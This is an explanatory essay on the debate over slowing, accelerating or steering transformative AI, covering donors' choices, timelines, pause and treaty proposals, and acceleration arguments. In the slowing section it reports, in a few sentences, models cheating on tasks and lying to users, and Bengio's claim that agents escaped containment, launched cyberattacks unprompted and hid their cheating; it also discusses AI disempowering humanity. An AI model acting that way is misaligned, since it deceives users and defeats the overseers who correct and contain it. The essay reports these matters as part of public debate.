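# Slowing, accelerating or steering AI: altruistic priorities if transformative AI is near

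## Transformative AI and the choice of pace: the background

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers now expect it within years, and a large share of them are in the effective altruism movement. They disagree about how to respond. Some want governments and companies to slow or stop AI development. Some want faster development, because AI could cure diseases and people die while they wait for the cures. Others care less about speed than about which systems companies build, in what order and with what safeguards. Some think that AI, however important, should not absorb all the effort that people put into good causes.

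### A donor's choice in late 2026

A donor with a million dollars to give away in December 2026 could fund a campaign to pause AI development. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the window for slowing AI is probably short, that grassroots groups have had far less money than the rest of the AI safety field, and that new money would help most within weeks rather than months. Gates founded one such group and so is not a neutral source.

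The donor could instead fund safety research. One nonprofit, Redwood Research, studies how to keep AI systems under control. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

The donor could instead buy malaria nets. Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 budget for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends to $1 billion, so one funder can support both AI work and global health. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Giving Tuesday*, a yearly letter to donors, that AI has to be the central focus, "but other things matter too".

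The nets are the safest of these options. They do most of their good within a few years, and the donor can be fairly sure that they work. The campaign helps only if transformative AI is close, more time would make it safer, public pressure can produce a slowdown and the slowdown would hold, all of which are uncertain. Safety research depends less on politics, but its results have to arrive before the AI systems they are meant to make safe. A researcher choosing a career faces the same problem in deciding how to spend years of work rather than money.

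The charitable sums at stake are growing. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say they will give away 80% of their equity, and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. But many of the donors who could fund efforts to slow AI would lose money if those efforts succeeded. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that the big funders have much of their own wealth in AI.

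### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The term "transformative AI" describes effects on the world, not likeness to a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also gave a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any of these tests:

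- it could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition;
- it could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages;
- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A fairly narrow system could count as transformative. An AI that only read papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. But the required effect is enormous. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. A technology as important as the internet or the smartphone would fall well short. Forecasters often replace the historical comparison with something they can measure. *Artificial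 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists two common substitutes: a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work.

Two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe an AI's abilities. AGI can do nearly all intellectual work at a human level or above. Superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Authors set different thresholds for these terms, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It requires superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

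Vague terms can still be useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but considers the question debatable. For planning, he prefers a threshold closer to Karnofsky's, such as the point at which AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress or could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong.

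A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to transformative AI arriving at different dates. Ord's have a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100, so a single date would not show how uncertain he is.

### Why the transition could be short

The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and the world adjusts to it. It could take decades, or far less time if AI takes over the work of improving AI.

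Progress is fast even before that happens. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get the same result from a third of the computing. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Human researchers did most of the work on algorithms. As AI systems do more of it, better AI speeds up the research, which then produces better AI sooner. In the extreme case, early superintelligent systems quickly build stronger ones, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* as an "intelligence explosion".

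In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose instead that each doubling of capability halves the time to the next. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the total never exceeds two years, however many doublings there are. This is called hyperbolic growth. No physical process sustains it for long. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually turn such growth into an S-shaped curve well before it approaches infinity, since each advance may require more research effort than the last. Nobody knows at what point this slowdown would come. If it comes late, there may be little time between the first worrying signs and the systems that people worried about, so decisions about pace would have to be made early.

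### Slowing, accelerating and steering

Slowing means making AI capabilities advance later or more slowly than they otherwise would. The mildest well-known example is the six-month pause on training the most powerful systems that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in a 2023 open letter. The AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a ban, which is at the other end of the range. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises their proposal as nations jointly forbidding advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

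Accelerating means making capabilities advance sooner, or opposing measures that would delay them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes an example of such opposition. Leading the Future, an American political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage AI regulation. An offshoot campaigns for data centres, which advance capabilities more directly by adding computing power.

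Steering means changing which AI people build, in what order and under what conditions. A funder steers by paying for pathogen sensors and vaccines before AI makes engineered viruses easier to design. A government steers by letting a company train a stronger model only after the previous one has passed safety tests. Several proposals from 2026 tie pace to safety in similar ways.

Slowing, accelerating and steering AI can be combined. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom (2026) recommends moving quickly until AGI is technically possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to test, so a month of waiting improves safety more at that stage than it does earlier. Pace can also differ between branches of the technology. A country could hold back general-purpose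 agents while investing heavily in narrow systems for drug discovery. Sorting people into those for and against a pause is therefore unhelpful, because someone may oppose a pause in 2026 in order to have one available later, when it would be more useful.

### The risks of launching and of waiting

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. This includes permanent technological stagnation, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could have, but not a world war from which humanity recovers, however terrible. A pause in AI development that became permanent might therefore count as an existential disaster, which is easy to overlook when people equate the term with extinction.

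Launch risk is the chance that deploying superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Background risk is the yearly risk that people and civilisation face until then. For individuals, it comes mostly from disease and old age, and about 170,000 people die each day from all causes. For civilisation, it comes from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares the decision of when to deploy superintelligence to that of a heart patient who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a more skilful surgeon. Waiting may improve the patient's chance of surviving the operation, but the patient may die before it takes place.

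Whether to wait depends partly on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are good or bad according to how they affect particular people, in this case those alive now. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts, whoever they turn out to be. Bostrom and colleagues express this contrast as the wish that humanity *eventually* reach its full potential and the wish that it do so *soon enough* for people now living to enjoy some of the benefits.

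People who agree on the risks can still disagree about whether to delay, depending on whether they take an impersonal or a person-affecting view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, that ten years of safety work would cut this to 15%, and that each year of waiting brings a 0.2% risk that some other disaster destroys civilisation, or about 2% over the decade. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 80% if it launches now and about 83% if it waits (0.98 × 0.85), so waiting is better on an impersonal view. But at today's death rate, roughly 7% of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes in those ten years. If a successful launch would have saved them, the delay lowers the average living person's chance of surviving to about 77%, and the person-affecting view favours launching now.

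### How the debate began

The idea of steering is older than the AI companies involved. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom, who worried about self-replicating nanotechnology at least as much as about AI, started from the premise that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, defences against nanotechnology should come before weapons made with it, and vaccines before new biological weapons.

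In the same pages, Bostrom also made an argument for acceleration, listing superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that once it existed it could help against most of the other threats. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument about sequence assumed that waiting would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence itself, an assumption that people who want a slowdown today reject. A year later, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) examined what would be lost through delay. It concluded that anyone who counts all future lives should put safety far ahead of speed, while those who count only existing people have to balance the two.

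For some years, only a few philosophers and futurists took up this question. Much of early effective altruism focused on poverty. Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to help the poorest. Open Philanthropy says it began making AI grants in 2015–2016. Karnofsky then put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which he considered high enough to make the risks a major priority. At about the same time, the political scientist Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance. Ord recalls in the piece for Forethought that he didn't know the term when he first met Dafoe. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

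In the 2020s AI moved towards the centre of altruistic work. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) drew many people into work on existential risk, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made short timelines seem much less eccentric. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how campaigners' demands grew from a "pause" in the 2023 letter to "prohibition" in the Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025, both from the same organisation.

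By the autumn of 2026 the argument had reached electoral politics. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Hashim and Irwin found that the political funds on the AI safety side had become a major force. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Under Fire over AI, Effective Altruism Wants to Tell Its Own Story* (2026) reports that the Trump administration and powerful people in Silicon Valley have bitterly criticized effective altruists, including for alarmism. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

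### Four positions

People who would slow or stop AI think that launch risk is high and that extra time would reduce it by enough to outweigh the harm of delay. People who would press ahead point to the deaths and dangers that advanced AI could prevent, or fear that restraint would only let less careful developers take the lead. Those who would steer AI want protective technologies developed early and the pace adjusted to evidence about safety. A fourth group accepts that the transition matters greatly but wants some altruistic effort to go elsewhere, either because the transition may be further off than many expect or because a child's death from malaria is just as bad in a year of rapid AI progress as in any other.

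People who disagree about the pace of AI development disagree first about when transformative AI will come. The best choice of work depends not only on the most likely date but also on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be right. Work aimed at an early arrival may be worth more than its odds suggest if few people are prepared for that case, while slow projects such as founding a research field are useful only if there is enough time. People also disagree about what would be lost through delay, whose losses count, and whether companies and rival states would comply with a slowdown.

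Slowing down might give developers time to make systems safer, but it might also build up an overhang, a stock of unused chips or ideas that lets capabilities jump when the restraint ends. Both camps worry about lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. A hasty launch could cause lock-in by putting too much power in a few hands, and so could the controls a government builds to enforce a ban.

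## The case for slowing or stopping

The argument for slowing AI is that making it safe may take more time than developers allow. Companies build AI in stages, each more capable than the last, and at each stage they have to learn how to make the next one safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, sets out the reasoning in a March 2026 essay. If developers move to the next stage before the safety work is done, they will build a system they cannot control. If that system is powerful enough, it will kill or disempower humanity, and nobody will get a second attempt. Developers therefore have to delay capabilities work whenever safety work falls behind.

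Carlsmith argues that unless opponents deny that this could really happen, their plan for cases where it does is that humanity dies.

The fullest argument that time will run short comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. Instead of writing these goals into code, developers use an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers had not solved easier problems either. In late 2025, users could still trick leading models into giving answers that developers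 had tried to prevent, and models cheated on tasks and lied to users.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave newer examples to the UN Security Council in September 2026. He said AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own initiative and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

These incidents show that developers do not fully control the systems they already have. They do not establish that a superintelligence built by the same methods would kill everyone, and nobody can test that safely. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they could not do so if the first serious one killed everyone.

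### A ban, a halt and a slowdown

Advocates of restraint disagree about how much to ask for and when it should end. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for the most, a worldwide ban. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they write that signatories might have to use military force against a country that pressed ahead, and that saving the human race would justify even a war.

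Yudkowsky and Soares set no end date for the ban, though they think eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". They would use the time to make people smarter because, as Carlsmith explains, they believe alignment is too hard for today's best researchers. In effect, the ban would last until people with enhanced intelligence had solved alignment.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI governance researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) mainly want governments to build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make a halt possible. This is a milder request than a "Halt", their term for a global moratorium on frontier AI. A government could agree to build the Off Switch without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone, because the same infrastructure would help keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. A halt would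 last until the field had justified confidence that it could continue safely, which might take decades.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives: light regulation much like today's, an American national project that races for superintelligence, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as "low" only under the halt. They rate the halt no better than medium on the risk of bad lock-in, and say its drawbacks include being difficult to implement and slowing the benefits of AI.

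The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published six months later would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies could keep using models like it but could not train new ones on that scale. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

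The treaty also restricts research, though Scher and colleagues concede that doing so is normally a bad idea. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing a model needs to a third each year, the amount needed will fall 243-fold (3⁵) in five years. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take about 4 × 10²¹, too few to need the inspectors' approval. The restrictions would end when the alignment field had a years-long record of solving its problems, experts agreed that the methods work for superintelligence, governments had strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project was ready to develop AI cautiously.

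Carlsmith wants restraint to last years rather than decades, with safety research on real AI systems continuing throughout. Developers would have to show that each new step was safe before taking it. He doubts that governments could sustain a ban for decades, partly because they would struggle to police algorithms research in rival countries.

Estimates of how long a pause would need to last range from years to decades, and much of the gap comes from disagreement about who will do the alignment research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, and hopes AI systems can safely do most of the work. If they can, even a short pause could allow a great deal of research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first AGIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and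 that people would have to trust or control these systems before anyone had learned how.

### Grace's case against fatalism

In 2022, most people who worried about AI did not seriously consider slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described a double standard among them. They had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which they knew was extremely ambitious, but thought it delusional to try to persuade people not to build a bad one. Grace was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, but she objected that people had rejected all of them with so little thought.

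She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries shun human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without an explicit agreement. Neglect can also delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

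Most of these technologies offered less profit and military power than AI does, so they show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for AI. But Grace also argued that coordination can be much easier than negotiating a treaty among rivals. Her example was that the whole world avoids eating sand, because almost nobody would gain from it. If building superintelligence would probably kill the builder, then spreading accurate information could be much of what is needed to stop people from building it. She found that strangers, including taxi drivers and a makeup artist, readily understood the danger, and she suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the AI safety community.

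Even a short delay seemed worthwhile to her. One more year gives the world eight billion person-years to improve matters, and public opinion can change a lot in that time, as it did in February 2020 when Covid was spreading.

### Public calls for restraint

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The leading laboratories did not stop, and Musk went on to compete with them through a new company, xAI. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would happen anyway. Later in 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement did not ask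 anyone to slow down.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. Unlike the 2023 letter, it set no fixed number of months. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

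In 2026 many of the warnings came from inside the companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote that "the world is in peril", though Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not say exactly why he left. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

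Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention, and his post about it had more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger, although he did urge other AI researchers to think twice about their work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

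Two weeks later Bengio told the Security Council that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He said developers should have to convince outside experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. On 8 October Bengio (2026) published an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable," he wrote, and he asked those who truly put safety first to leave their companies. The following week he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026).

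Grace was right that many people could be persuaded and that opinion can shift quickly. A subject that was close to taboo in 2022 reached the Security Council in under four years. The audience had changed more than the arguments had over that period. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that people more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law against superintelligent models.

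Another of Grace's guesses, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, looks weaker, and she admitted to having little evidence for it. Bengio writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches to the Security Council very similar to his own, while their companies' drive towards self-improving AI continued relentlessly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves and want governments or other outsiders to restrain everyone. Convincing the leaders may therefore achieve little unless somebody can also restrain their competitors.

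### How high the risk has to be

The argument is weakest in moving from a serious risk to a ban. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that many experts think the chance is about that high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. Governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

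That comparison is a good argument for strict regulation but a poor one for decades of waiting, because the value of waiting depends on how far the risk falls in the meantime. If two years of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 1%, a two-year delay would achieve most of what a thirty-year ban could. If no amount of work would reduce the risk, a temporary ban would only postpone it, and the choice would be between accepting it and giving up superintelligence permanently.

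Carlsmith criticises advocates who talk as though restraint were worthwhile even if the risk is 1% or less, no matter how fast safety work is progressing. He also criticises those who would end restraint only after something like a formal proof of safety. Background risk continues during a pause, so at some point another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes. Bengio's rule that no level of risk is acceptable has the same problem, because waiting also carries some risk of catastrophe.

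Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the risk is far above 10%. They accept that a reckless leader might take a gamble with a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But they think the real odds are so bad that building superintelligence is suicide, and that no sensible person would weigh its benefits. Their case therefore depends on their estimate of the risk, which is its most disputed claim. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the risk today, the length of the ban should depend on how quickly people can reduce that risk.

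Scher and colleagues have a better answer, which holds even if the risk is much lower. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but nobody knows whether it would be enough, and governments would also need time to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power. They therefore want an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders can end early. A ban that lasts too long is easier to correct than a launch that comes too soon, which nobody can undo.

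This answer assumes that leaders would lift the ban once further delay stopped helping, but the proposed conditions could make that difficult. Requiring broad scientific consensus might let a minority of doubters prolong the ban past that point. The treaty would also require a long record of solving alignment problems. During the halt, researchers could build that record only on systems of limited ability, while Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear in more capable ones. Carlsmith's step-by-step approach avoids this difficulty, but only by allowing people to build some of those more capable systems sooner.

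### Restraint or technical safety work

MIRI began as a technical research organisation and started shifting its focus to policy and communications in mid-2023. According to its 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. On this view, a donor who pays for another alignment researcher is funding work that cannot finish in time. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models.

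A donor can favour restraint without being so pessimistic, because delay gives every safety researcher more time, including those the donor does not fund. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 people work on technical AI safety. A one-year delay gives them a combined 2,000 more years of work before dangerous systems arrive. A campaigner who raises the chance of that delay by one in 2,000 therefore adds as much research, on average, as an extra researcher does in a year. So a small chance of success need not rule out campaigning, although this calculation leaves out the downsides of delay and the chance that a campaign backfires, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how far one campaigner shifts the odds.

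Bengio's letter makes a related argument to people who already have safety jobs at the leading companies. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in this advice, because the letter also invites researchers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero does technical work, so he is advising researchers to leave the companies but continue working on technical safety.

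Carlsmith supports serious effort on restraint but objects to giving up technical work for it. He argues that doing so would make sense only for someone highly confident that humanity can't survive without banning advanced AI for several decades, and he sees many other possibilities. If no slowdown happens, humanity's chances will depend heavily on how much researchers have learned about making AI safe. If governments manage a three-year slowdown, someone has to use that time well. Technical findings can also strengthen the case for restraint, for example by showing politicians that a model deceives its developers.

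He also doubts that enhanced humans could take over the job. Developing the enhancements, raising or altering the people and waiting for them to do the research would probably take more than a decade, and these people might still have to study real AI systems. If a ban collapsed before then, the world would have powerful chips and little new knowledge of how to use them safely.

The evidence is therefore not strong enough to justify funding only restraint, though spending the *next* dollar on it is easier to justify. A donor can agree with Carlsmith and still give a million dollars to a campaign, if campaigns are as short of money as Gates says. A machine learning researcher with no talent for politics has a good reason to stay in technical work.

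## The case for pressing ahead

Opposition to slowing AI became a movement in 2022, when Twitter users, mostly under pseudonyms, began to call themselves effective accelerationists, a play on effective altruism. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos, argued that civilisation grows by capturing more energy, and that markets and technology should drive this growth without central control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a similar message to a wider public in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, later helped to fund Leading the Future.

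The movement offered more slogans than arguments about risk. Other writers have since argued more carefully for speeding up AI, some out of concern for other people and some for the sake of profit or national power.

### Lives lost to delay

Matthew Barnett makes the altruistic case in the most detail. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), he argues that advanced AI would bring new medicines and prosperity to billions of people now alive. He gives little weight to effects over millions of years because nobody can predict them. He points out that experts on housing policy have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do in twenty or thirty years.

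Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom AI might have saved. His figure is too high, since about 620 million people die in ten years at the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites. But the case against the ten-year delay still holds, because one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. This assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that year, so the true threshold is probably lower.

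Someone who thinks a year of safety research could achieve that much can accept Barnett's reasoning and still want a pause. Barnett favours speed because he believes the risk is very low and delay would barely reduce it. In an earlier post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, he suggested that acceleration makes sense for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%. His later version is better because it also accounts for how far delay would lower that risk.

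People who care about future generations object that the loss from extinction would go far beyond the deaths of those now alive. Barnett answers that this reasoning fits an asteroid better than AI. A large enough asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would remain and might build a civilisation and spread through space. He thinks this would be a disaster for eight billion people but not an astronomical loss, and he suspects that many people who disagree simply prefer their own species. He argues that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would contain more or less of value than a human one.

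If nobody knows what AI successors would be like, that is a reason to wait, because surviving humans could still create them after learning more, but nobody could bring humanity back. Barnett replies that delay might only postpone a world run by AI, and that advocates of delay need to show that it would make that world permanently better.

Narrow medical systems might save many of the same lives at less risk, but Barnett doubts it. In a reply to readers, he writes that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed other industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose agents to do much more for health because they could speed up the whole economy, though he accepts that the same abilities make them dangerous. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism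 Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison is fair about the benefits but not the risks, because no serious person in 1880 thought that electricity might kill everyone.

Barnett also starts from a presumption of liberty, because enforcing caution requires coercion. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak made the point more bluntly, saying a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would require far less surveillance than that, but policing research into algorithms might require that much, and the treaty MIRI drafted would attempt both.

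### A technology that will come anyway

Another view is that nobody really has the choice to hold AI back. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor. The paper argues that inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. In 1886, two men on different continents discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. By the paper's estimate, the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

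Advocates of pressing ahead also argue that AI differs from the technologies that societies have held back. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also generate electricity, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is a harder case for these advocates, but they reply that clones would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They expect AI to bring benefits quickly in almost every industry, so that a country that refused it would soon fall behind.

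This argument is good against anyone who hopes to prevent advanced AI forever, but much weaker against a pause, because Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a technology may be possible. GPT-4 was trained two years after it became feasible, and the world has gone about thirty years without human cloning. Many advocates of slowing AI would be satisfied with a delay between those two lengths. In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to Mechanize, Drago adds that people can influence which technologies come first even if they cannot choose whether those technologies arrive.

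Inevitability is not a reason to hurry, either. If AI will arrive whatever anyone does, speeding it up only changes the date, and an earlier date is better only if the benefits of having AI sooner outweigh the added risk. Mechanize's founders think they do, and *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* reports that Besiroglu wants a fully automated economy as soon as possible. But their argument depends on the benefits to lives and prosperity, and evidence of inevitability, such as the history of the telephone, does not strengthen it.

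### National power and profit

If someone will build transformative AI anyway, who builds it may matter a great deal. Many Americans argue that a democracy should build it before China does. Their argument depends on China continuing even if the United States stopped, and on a democratic lead making the outcome safer or freer.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds a conditional version of this view. In July 2026 he asked for tighter controls on the chips and training methods that help China build powerful models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. In September he called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. By December he held that the United States should pause only if China does too. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him calling the chances of a global pause "very low" but adding that "we should try".

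The same reasoning applies to companies. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that careful developers can pay for expensive monitoring, or wait when something looks dangerous, only while they are ahead. If they stopped now, less careful rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

A lead helps with safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. If two rivals both refuse to stop first, neither will get the time it hoped for, which is why Amodei wants a joint pause, though he doubts it will happen. The lead may also be too short to be useful. Axios reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, matched the best American systems in July 2026.

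Other executives argue for spreading AI widely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said in July that openly available models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Four days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that "personal superintelligence" for everyone would protect against a few companies and governments controlling AI. A slowdown would need the kind of central control that both men fear, although neither was arguing mainly about pace. The danger of concentrated power is a reason to put any restraint under democratic oversight. Open release is also dangerous, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

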